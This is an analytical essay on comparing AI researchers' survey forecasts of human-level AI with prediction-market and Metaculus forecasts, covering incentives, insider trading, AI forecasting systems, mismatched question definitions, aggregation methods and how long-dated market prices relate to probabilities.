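Even a proper scoring rule can reward misreporting if a forecaster cares less about points that arrive years later. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who said a question about an antitrust lawsuit would earn him many points if it resolved "yes", but probably couldn't resolve "no" for five years, when he wouldn't care about his score. Questions about whether AGI will arrive by a distant year have the same asymmetry. Someone who believes the chance is 30%, and cares half as much about points awarded at the deadline as about those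 awarded when AGI arrives, does best by reporting 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. This would make AGI look closer than forecasters believe it is. One forecaster's comment doesn't show how common this behaviour is, so it is unclear whether it explains any of the gap between Metaculus and the surveys.

### Who stands behind the number

A price doesn't show how many people traded or what they know. Company and financial markets account for about $800 million of trading on Kalshi, or 1% of its total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. That money is spread across many contracts, and a contract's volume can come from a few people trading repeatedly. The cost of moving the price is a better measure than volume. If $2,000 is enough to move a contract from 40% to 50%, the price may reflect only the opinion of the last person who spent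 that much.

Thin markets are also easier to move with misleading information. In 2017, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents before ending the day at 70 cents, according to a news report that Sempere and Lawsen quote. Someone could publish a fake benchmark result to move the price in a market about AI.

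Written explanations on forecasting sites can show whether anyone with knowledge of AI took part. But contestants have a reason to keep their best arguments to themselves, since rivals could use them. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus had commented on about a fifth of their questions or fewer. One top forecaster said he had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes eventually required each participant to publish at least three comments.

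The right mix of participants depends on the purpose of the comparison. Generalists with good forecasting records provide a more independent check on AI researchers, but they may miss technical facts. AI researchers trading in a market would know those facts, but the prices could reflect their shared biases, as happened when scientists traded on whether findings in their own fields would replicate.

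### Inside information

Staff at AI companies know things about coming models that outside experts cannot. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Kalshi and Polymarket once courted people with inside information, arguing that insiders' bets made prices more informative. Both now have rules against insider trading. In March 2026, Polymarket clarified its bans on trading with stolen information or illegal tips and on trading by people who can influence the outcome, according to *Prediction markets tighten insider trading controls as political scrutiny grows* (2026).

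AI companies have tightened their rules as well. OpenAI prohibits employees from using confidential company information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, according to its spokesperson in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Google calls betting on confidential information a serious breach of its policies. Apple addressed the matter in a company filing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026). In March 2026, Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that few of the more than 100 firms it contacted had explicit rules of this kind.

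The clearest case involving an AI company is at OpenAI, which fired an employee in early 2026 for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI has not disclosed which trades the employee made. The analytics firm Unusual Whales also found 77 suspicious positions, in 60 accounts, on events related to OpenAI. In one instance, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before the company unveiled its web browser, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The timing suggests inside knowledge but doesn't prove it, since nobody has publicly identified the account owners.

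Prosecutors have described another case in more detail, though it concerns search rankings, not AI. In May 2026, the US government charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using internal search data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket. According to KIOS's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026), he bet that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025 when most traders gave this almost no chance. Other users noticed his account's large bets and urged one another to copy them. Such copying can move a price much further than the insider's bets alone would, and it can also move a price when the large trader has no inside information.

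Exchanges can't catch every insider. Kalshi's chief executive argues that transparent trading helps expose them (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*), but S&P Global (2026) reports that platforms lack the capacity to spot them unless the pattern is obvious, such as a perfect betting record. An employee who makes one modest bet would be hard to distinguish from a lucky outsider.

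Insider trading can make a market much more accurate than outside experts, even if the experts reason as well as public information allows. Suppose experts give each of ten rumoured model launches a 30% chance of happening this month, and three happen. The experts are calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. If employees trade on what they know, they might move the market to 95% on the three real launches and 5% on the other seven, for a score of 0.0025.

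Insiders' trades are useful to a reader who only wants to know whether the launch will happen, but they spoil the comparison for someone testing expert judgement. A tester can use prices from before the unexplained jump, or choose questions whose answers no company knows in advance. Inside information also tends to concern the next few weeks or months. An employee may know the date of a launch, but no insider knows the year HLMI will arrive. A market's success on product launches is therefore weak evidence that its forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are accurate.

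### Copying between forecasts

Agreement between two forecasts is stronger evidence if neither influenced the other. Suppose traders who have studied AI progress would price a milestone at 10%. They then read a survey in which researchers put the probability at 30%, and the price rises to 28%. The market now seems to confirm the survey, although the traders' own research pointed to a much lower figure. The influence can also go the other way if survey respondents look up Metaculus before answering.

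The dates of the forecasts help to show which group could have influenced the other. Forecasters on Metaculus in early 2026 could have read the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but not those of the 2024 round, which appeared in September 2026. Respondents to the 2024 round could have seen the Metaculus forecasts available when they answered. A tester who wants independent figures can use the last staked forecast made before the survey was published and ask respondents whether they looked at any market.

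When forecasters on a platform copy each other, the crowd looks larger than it is. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen judged that someone who entered the community median on every Metaculus question could reach the site's top 100 within a few months. If many people did this, a thousand forecasts might contain only a few hundred independent opinions. Copied forecasts also slow the aggregate's response to news if the people who entered them rarely update them.

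### Motives behind unstaked predictions

Unstaked forecasters may still have strong reasons to prefer one answer, such as protecting their professional reputation. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled the effect of reputation in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Forecasters who want to seem well informed are tempted to stay closer to the consensus than their evidence warrants if their audience takes them to be honest. In a contest with a single winner, they move too far from it. A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2029 might say 2035 to colleagues who expect 2045, while a commentator with the same private forecast who is competing for attention might say 2027.

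A forecaster's reputation also benefits when their wrong predictions are forgotten. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters who enter many competitions can choose which results to publicise. Public predictions are even easier to select from, because nobody keeps a complete list of them. A record that begins with someone's famous correct call will make them look better than one that includes every prediction they made.

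Commercial interests and advocacy can affect both the date people predict and how they describe it. A company head seeking investment and a campaigner for urgent regulation both benefit if people believe that powerful AI is near, while a company that wants to avoid regulation may benefit if people believe it is far off. An anonymous survey weakens these motives because one respondent's answer barely changes the result and earns no publicity. Respondents may still lean towards answers that make their field seem important.

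A market can show that an expert's prediction differs from the view of people with money at stake, but not why. If a chief executive gives a milestone an 80% chance and traders give it 30%, the executive may be promoting the company or may have seen an unreleased model.

### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters on several tests, which changes what a staked forecast is. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms and on questions made by applying templates to data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also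 the first AI model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, so the data do not rule out either equal accuracy or small differences. The superforecasters last answered questions for the test in 2024, and the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

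A direct contest in early 2026 had a similar result. Metaculus had ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer 99 of the questions in its tournament for AI systems, and combined the forecasts of the ten best AI systems into a team. The Pro team led by 1.25 points a question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.247). On yes-or-no questions, that lead means the AI team gave the correct answer about 1% less probability than the Pros did. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20 points, which corresponds to the AI team giving the correct answer about 18% less probability. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the AI systems couldn't copy them.

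In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a Metaculus Cup with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reported that Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Luck plays a part in any one contest, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

AI systems have also made large profits on Kalshi. A developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Such profits depend on speed as well as judgement. Scott Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a person may need hours to find and study one mispriced contract, while an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the gain, partly because his system had already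 made most of the easy profits. AI traders may have made prices more accurate by correcting mispriced contracts, so a market's older record may understate how good a benchmark it is now.

AI forecasting systems may also have made forecasts less independent. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of AI systems in its spring tournament, the ten highest-ranked respondents outside its own staff all used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. If such systems do much of the trading in two markets, the markets could agree because the systems rely on similar models. Adding systems to a team stopped helping once it had about ten, and larger teams did worse.

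AI systems make it easier to get a forecast on exactly the question an expert answered. Alexander paid $8 to ask FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. These forecasts are unstaked, even if the same systems compete for prizes elsewhere. They are reassuringly consistent, but no one can score them until 2040.

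That delay is the main limit on using AI systems to check AI timelines. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them rigorously over several years. Human records don't provide the missing long-range evidence. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But 300 days is still short compared with the horizon of a forecast for 2042.

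AI may also be an unusually hard subject for superforecasters. Alexander notes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened in the past, which may work badly when AI's abilities are growing quickly. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies for each one.

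## Putting both forecasts on the same question

An expert prediction and a staked forecast address the same question only if six things match: the event, the criteria for deciding whether it happened, the date of the forecast, any condition attached to it, the form of the answer, and the method of combining many answers into one. If any of these differs, a forecaster can look inaccurate because a tester scored them on a question they never answered.

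### Definitions of human-level AI

Predictions about "human-level AI" refer to several different events. The AI Impacts surveys ask about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and full automation of labour, which concerns occupations. Grace and colleagues define full automation as the point at which, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions ask when the machines will be feasible, not when they will be adopted, and neither specifies a test for whether that point has been reached.

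LEAP's question about AGI is more detailed. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the same account defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so even a careful reader could use the wrong definition when comparing forecasts.

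Metaculus's main AGI question requires a single unified system to meet several criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* quotes the criterion that the system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges question it by text, image and audio to find out whether it is human.

The real-money contracts depend on what companies announce. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* describes a Kalshi contract that pays out if any company, public or private, explicitly announces that it has achieved AGI. An announcement of a "near-AGI" system doesn't count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* covers a narrower contract on OpenAI alone. Polymarket has also hosted trading on an OpenAI announcement. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave such an announcement an 11% to 15% chance in the following year, while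 Manifold's traders thought AGI itself was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after.

| Question | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 (2023 survey), 2042 (2024 survey) |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 (2023 survey) |
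| LEAP, AGI | Most panelists agree that a system meets LEAP's criteria | 50% by 2050, if it happens before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a set of tests | September 2032 (March 2026) |
| Kalshi, any company | A company announces that it has achieved AGI | 71% before 2030 (June 2026) |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |

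The Metaculus date comes from Longterm Wiki, which stored a copy of the question page.

The two Kalshi prices differ by 27 points, although both contracts have "achieve AGI" in their titles. Some of that difference may reflect the two months between them, but the contract on any company should always cost at least as much as the OpenAI contract, because an OpenAI announcement would settle both. Neither price is much evidence about HLMI. A trader who expects some company to claim AGI early could pay 71 cents for the contract on any company while believing that HLMI is decades away.

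Suppose a company announces AGI in 2029, when machines still can't do most physical work. A researcher who gave HLMI a 5% chance by 2030 was right to be sceptical, and scores 0.0025 on their own question (on the 0-to-1 Brier scale). If a tester scores both forecasts against the Kalshi outcome, the researcher gets 0.90 and the market, which gave 71%, gets 0.08. The market appears far more accurate, but the researcher was forecasting HLMI, not an announcement.

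A stricter definition doesn't always produce a later date, so a tester can't simply adjust the dates to correct for different definitions. LEAP's criteria are easier to meet than HLMI's in some ways, since they leave out physical work and allow a system to cost more than a human, yet LEAP's date is later. LEAP also requires a commercial product and the panel's agreement, which may add some years. The respondents also differ, because LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, according to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

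### Tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts survey provides the best evidence of how far wording can move a forecast. In 2023, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The survey team put the HLMI question to 1,714 researchers and the full automation question to 774 others from the same pool. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

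The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Respondents to the full automation question first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
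- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

The choice of question can reverse the verdict on the experts. If machines became able to do all tasks and all occupations in 2080, the HLMI forecast would look 33 years too early and the full automation forecast 36 years too late.

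Readers mostly see the earlier date, the one for HLMI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the HLMI figure, one gave both, and none gave only the full automation figure. If articles usually reported the full automation date instead, the gap between the surveyed researchers and a market that forecasts AGI sooner than they do would look much larger.

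### Asking for a year or a probability

The survey also asked about timing in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, though someone with settled beliefs should give consistent answers to both questions.

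The raw answers show the same pattern without any curve fitting. People asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

This effect is nearly twice as large as the nine-year gap between the latest AI Impacts survey and Metaculus. Kalshi's AGI contracts set a deadline, and their price gives the probability, so they are closer to the question form that produced later dates. A tester comparing a ten-year contract with the survey should therefore start from the answers to the ten-year question, not from the published curve, which mixes both forms.

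### From individual answers to a published date

The survey team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two of the answers but usually not the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the probability on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. The aggregate barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable. Poor fits matter more when scoring individual researchers, so the raw answers are better for that purpose.

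The choice between a mean and a median matters much more. Respondents gave a mean chance of 18.3% and a median of 10% that HLMI would arrive within ten years. The mean was higher because a minority gave high probabilities. If HLMI arrives in that time, the mean scores 0.67 and the median 0.81. If it doesn't, the mean scores 0.03 and the median 0.01.

Averaging years instead of probabilities would not work, because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

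Adamczewski's preferred summary takes medians and combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches those probabilities in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Most of the change in the 50% date comes from adding the occupation answers, since the median year for each question is about the same under his method as under the original one. Using medians affects the rest of the curve more, but he says he has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

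The 2023 survey could look 14 years late compared with a Metaculus date of 2033 if its headline date came from the question about tasks, 83 years late if it came from the question about occupations, and 40 years late if it combined both. Adamczewski recommends reporting a range of dates, partly because the respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

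Staked forecasts are also hard to compare when platforms report different aggregates. The Manifold market uses the same criteria as the Metaculus question but showed an expected date of 2036, about four years later than Metaculus. An expected date is a mean, while Metaculus shows a median. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2032 or 2047 has a median of 2032 and a mean of 2036, so the two forecasts might not disagree at all. The gap could also arise because the Manifold market had only 23 traders, compared with about 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus, or because the two figures may come from different months.

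### Conditions and the LEAP conversion

A forecast that assumes a condition can't be compared directly with one that doesn't. HLMI forecasts assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but a market price includes the chance that a war or disaster stops research. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on that assumption, and sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would prevent it by then. Their overall probability is 0.9 × 50% = 45%. If the disruption happens, traders who bet on HLMI lose their money, but the researcher's forecast can't be scored because its assumption didn't hold.

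The condition in LEAP's AGI question has a larger effect. In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts then gave dates on the assumption that this happens. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Outright |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
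| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' outright probability reaches 50% when their conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which puts their outright median at about 2057. This is about seven years later than the headline date of 2050, so the gap from the AI Impacts date of 2042 is about 15 years rather than the eight implied by the headline date. Superforecasters also gave 80%, so their conditional median of 2047 corresponds to an outright 40% chance by that year.

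Treating the experts' headline forecast as unconditional would distort their score. If the panel hasn't agreed by 2050 that AGI exists, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and one of 40% scores 0.16. If it has agreed, the scores are 0.25 and 0.36.

The conversion is only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of each expert's product. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century, and, if it does, a 30%, 50% and 80% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 28.5%, 40% and 32%, with a median of 32%. A more accurate conversion would multiply each expert's answers before taking the median.

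### Forecasting what a panel will say

A question in LEAP's first survey rounds caused a dispute over what the answers meant. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of that year. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

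The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Some readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that a share of panelists isn't a probability. Readers also objected that a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true, so even a probability of being the best match would not be the chance that AI does everything the scenario describes.

Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Under a squared-error score, the best answer for both is 23%, even though the first expert sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance.

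On 25 November 2025, the institute corrected the post *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The corrected description is accurate, but it doesn't show how respondents understood the question. Some may have entered their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the average mixes two kinds of answer. Either way, the average isn't directly comparable with a market price.

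The AGI question from spring 2026 avoids part of this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer is a real probability, but it is still a forecast of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI itself. An expert who expects AGI in 2048 and thinks the panel will take two years to recognise it should answer 2050. The panel may also no longer exist by then, since the institute said in its launch post that it planned to run LEAP for three years.

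### When the forecasters answered

Expert opinion doesn't change at a steady rate, so a tester can't correct an old survey by subtracting a fixed number of years for its age. The aggregate HLMI date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years. It had moved by only one year in the previous six.

Even answers to the same survey can rest on different information. In LEAP's spring round, respondents forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the record measured by the evaluation group METR was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, which was ambitious before METR published that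 result but cautious afterwards.

### A comparison with matched criteria

Bright Line Watch, a research group that surveys political scientists about the state of US democracy, provides a good example of matching questions. In its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), 568 of these experts forecast six events, such as the president suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. The group took the questions from its own Metaculus tournament, which has a $10,000 prize pool, and gave the experts the exact resolution criteria and fine print. Three AI forecasting systems, from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, answered the same questions. One problem remains, which is that the report mentions no reward for the experts' accuracy, so it compares experts who had no money at stake with forecasters who were competing for prizes.

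The forecasts were close on some questions. For a suspension of habeas corpus in 2027–2028, they ranged from 4% to 11%. They were further apart on whether the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in the same period. Metaculus put the probability at 45%, while the experts and AI systems put it between 11% and 24%.

Bright Line Watch adjusted the expert medians in that comparison to fit how often similar events had happened, because the experts' past forecasts of such events were too pessimistic. The adjustment is sensible for someone who wants the best forecast. But the unadjusted medians, which the group also published, are a better test of the experts' judgement, because the adjustment uses a track record that the experts didn't apply.

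The dates also differ. Mantic's system answered on 16 June, the experts between 10 and 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. Metaculus forecasters therefore had at least two more weeks of news than the experts. The passage of time matters even without news, because an event with a fixed deadline has fewer days left in which to happen. If the event is equally likely on every remaining day, a probability q with D days left should become

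1 − (1 − q)^(d/D)

when d days are left. A forecast of 30% on 16 June for an event by the end of 2026 should fall to 23% by 11 August, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything. Bright Line Watch used this kind of adjustment to follow the Metaculus forecasts over the year. It would work less well for AGI, since the chance of AGI arriving in a given month presumably rises as AI improves.

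The biggest limitation for a direct test is that the experts answered only six questions in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), while the tournament has 39 for each two-year period. Four of the six concern 2027–2028, so the full set can't be scored until the end of 2028. Even then, luck could easily decide a comparison over six events.

Forecasters can interpret the same question differently or know different facts. Metaculus forecasters gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Preseen's system gave 100% and FutureSearch's 99%, because a former chief of the Navy Reserve had already filed to run for Congress within six months of active service. Metaculus then resolved the question as "yes". On whether any state would lose its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, Preseen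 gave 98% and Metaculus 3%, but Bright Line Watch did not think there was enough evidence to resolve the question. Metaculus annulled a question about company mergers after the AI systems' answers drew attention to cases that exposed errors in the question's criteria.

These disputes greatly affected how much the forecasters appeared to agree. Across the open questions for 2025–2026, the correlation between Metaculus and the median AI forecast was only 0.30. For 2027–2028, when no event could already have met the criteria, it was 0.88. Part of that increase comes from events that had already happened once and that everyone expected to happen again. Without them, the correlation was 0.65, still more than twice the 2025–2026 figure. Questions about AGI could cause the same kind of dispute, since some researchers think AGI already exists. Their forecasts for 2030 would depend on how they expect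 the organiser to rule rather than on how fast they expect AI to improve.

Bright Line Watch also asked what would happen if each event took place, and some forecasters may have ignored the condition. FutureSearch's system clearly did so in one of its explanations. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that a leading opposition politician will be investigated, and an 80% chance of charges if that happens. They should answer 80% to the conditional question, but if they forget the condition, they will answer 40%. LEAP's experts could have made the same mistake. If some of them gave 2050 as their unconditional date for AGI, converting it to 2057 counts their doubts about AGI twice.

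## Reading a probability from the price of a distant event

To compare a survey with a market on the same question, a tester has to convert the market's price into a probability. For an event a few weeks away, treating 40 cents as 40% usually introduces little error. For AGI by 2040, the price and the probability can be far apart even if every trader is well informed, because the price also depends on how much traders bet, what their money could earn elsewhere, and how much they will value a dollar if AGI arrives.

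### When a price equals the average belief

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a price need not match the traders' average belief. The traders in his model disagree about the event, care only about expected profit, and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Anyone who thinks the "yes" share is too cheap spends their whole budget on it, and everyone else spends theirs on "no". A "yes" share and a "no" share together cost $1, so if the "yes" price is π, "yes" buyers must supply a fraction π of all the money. The price therefore settles where

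π = the share of traders whose belief is above π

Suppose 60% of traders give AGI a 2% chance by some date and the other 40% give it a 50% chance. Their average belief is 21%, but the price is 40 cents, because 40% of the money is on "yes". Manski proves that at a price of π dollars, the average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At 50 cents, the range is 25% to 75%. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI before 2030 was priced at 71 cents in June 2026, which gives a range of 50% to 92%.

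Few people bet everything they have on a small edge, though. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model of more cautious traders, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount. A trader with wealth y and belief p then buys

y(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts. With $1,000, a belief of 75% and a price of 66 cents, that comes to about 401 contracts, which cost $265. Manski's trader would spend the full $1,000. Because these purchases grow in proportion to the gap between belief and price, buying and selling balance exactly at the average belief, with richer traders counting for more. If the traders in the AGI example behaved this way and were equally rich, the price would be 21 cents.

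Wolfers and Zitzewitz also modelled traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief. The gap grew as traders disagreed more, and it was largest for prices near $0 or $1. AI researchers disagree so widely about timelines that the price in a market among them could be far from their average belief.

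*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that Manski missed the point because supporters of markets claim that prices predict events well, not that they equal the average belief. It adds that Manski offers no better way of combining what traders know. This reply is fair if prices have a good record at the horizon in question, but there are reasons to expect a bad record for contracts lasting many years.

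### Fees, long shots and thin trading

Small costs matter most for unlikely events. Suppose a contract on an AI breakthrough within a year trades at 4 cents, and a trader thinks the chance is 1%. A "no" share costs 96 cents and pays 99 cents on average, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, the trader earns more by leaving the money there and has no reason to push the price down to 1 cent. A one-cent fee would cut the return to about 2%. A price of a few cents can therefore be several times the probability that informed people would give.

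Thin trading also makes the probability less certain. If the best offer to buy is 30 cents and the best offer to sell is 50 cents, people usually take the midpoint, 40 cents, as the probability, even though nobody may have traded at that price. In Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Contracts on AGI are in that group, so their trading volume is worth checking. However, *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013), an older study of markets lasting at least about a month, found no significant link between trading volume and calibration. Heavy trading won't necessarily remove a bias that comes from the length of the contract.

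### The no-trade band

That bias comes from the money a bet ties up. Suppose all traders share the belief p, their money could earn r a year elsewhere, and the contract resolves in T years. A dollar paid then is worth e^(−rT) today. If stakes earn no interest:

- Traders buy "yes" only at a price below p·e^(−rT).
- Traders buy "no" only if it costs less than (1 − p)·e^(−rT), which means a "yes" price above 1 − (1 − p)·e^(−rT).

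Between those two prices, neither share is worth buying, so traders have no financial incentive to correct the price, and it can stay anywhere in this band indefinitely. The band is 1 − e^(−rT) wide, whatever the traders believe.

If a contract resolves in 14 years, around the end of 2040, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere, the band is 43 cents wide. The second column of the table gives the band for two beliefs, and the third shows how the band changes if the exchange invests all stakes at 3% and pays the proceeds to the winners.

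| Shared belief | Stakes earn nothing | Stakes earn 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23 to 66 cents | 35 to 48 cents |
| 60% | 34 to 77 cents | 52 to 65 cents |

If traders earn no interest on their stakes, a price of 50 cents on a distant event is consistent with any shared belief from about 12.5% to 87.5%. The range is narrower for contracts with nearer deadlines. Kalshi's contract on an AGI announcement before 2030 was priced at 71 cents with three and a half years to run, and without interest that price would be consistent with shared beliefs from 67% to 82%.

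Disagreement among traders doesn't make the price a reliable estimate of the probability. Page and Clemen derive the same condition for each trader separately. At 50 cents on the 14-year contract, only people who put the chance above 87.5% or below 12.5% have a reason to bet. That excludes most of the surveyed AI researchers, if they answered honestly. Even someone certain that AGI will arrive by 2040 shouldn't pay more than 57 cents to hold the contract to the end. A trader can plan to sell sooner, but then has to find a buyer who faces the same calculation.

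Interest paid by the exchange narrows the band, because only the difference between its rate and the rate traders can earn elsewhere matters. If the exchange pays 3% and traders can earn 4% elsewhere, the bands for probabilities of 40% and 60% no longer overlap, and if the rates are equal, the band disappears. Intrade, the exchange that Page and Clemen studied, paid interest only on balances above $20,000, and at the rate of an ordinary bank account. They suggest this was too little for the best traders. A trader who makes 2% on each bet and can make five bets a year gives up a return of more than 10% by locking the money into a long-dated contract for that year. Before reading a long-dated price on Kalshi or Polymarket as a probability, a tester should check whether the exchange pays interest on that contract, and at what rate. A Metaculus forecast ties up no money, so it has no such band.

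### How long contracts have turned out

Page and Clemen used 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 to test their theory that prices drift towards 50 cents. Suppose a contract trades at 80 cents and traders want a 10% return for waiting. A buyer has to believe the event is at least 88% likely, which is 8 points above the price, while a seller has to believe it is less than 78% likely, which is 2 points below. More buyers than sellers drop out, and the price falls. For cheap contracts, more sellers drop out and the price rises.

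In the data, events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. This bias was larger in political markets, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%, and in prices from more than 100 days before resolution. Buying contracts priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below it would have earned 9.55% on average in the later half of the markets. Traders who wanted a 25% annual return for tying up their money would have gained nothing from doing this, which may be why the bias lasted.

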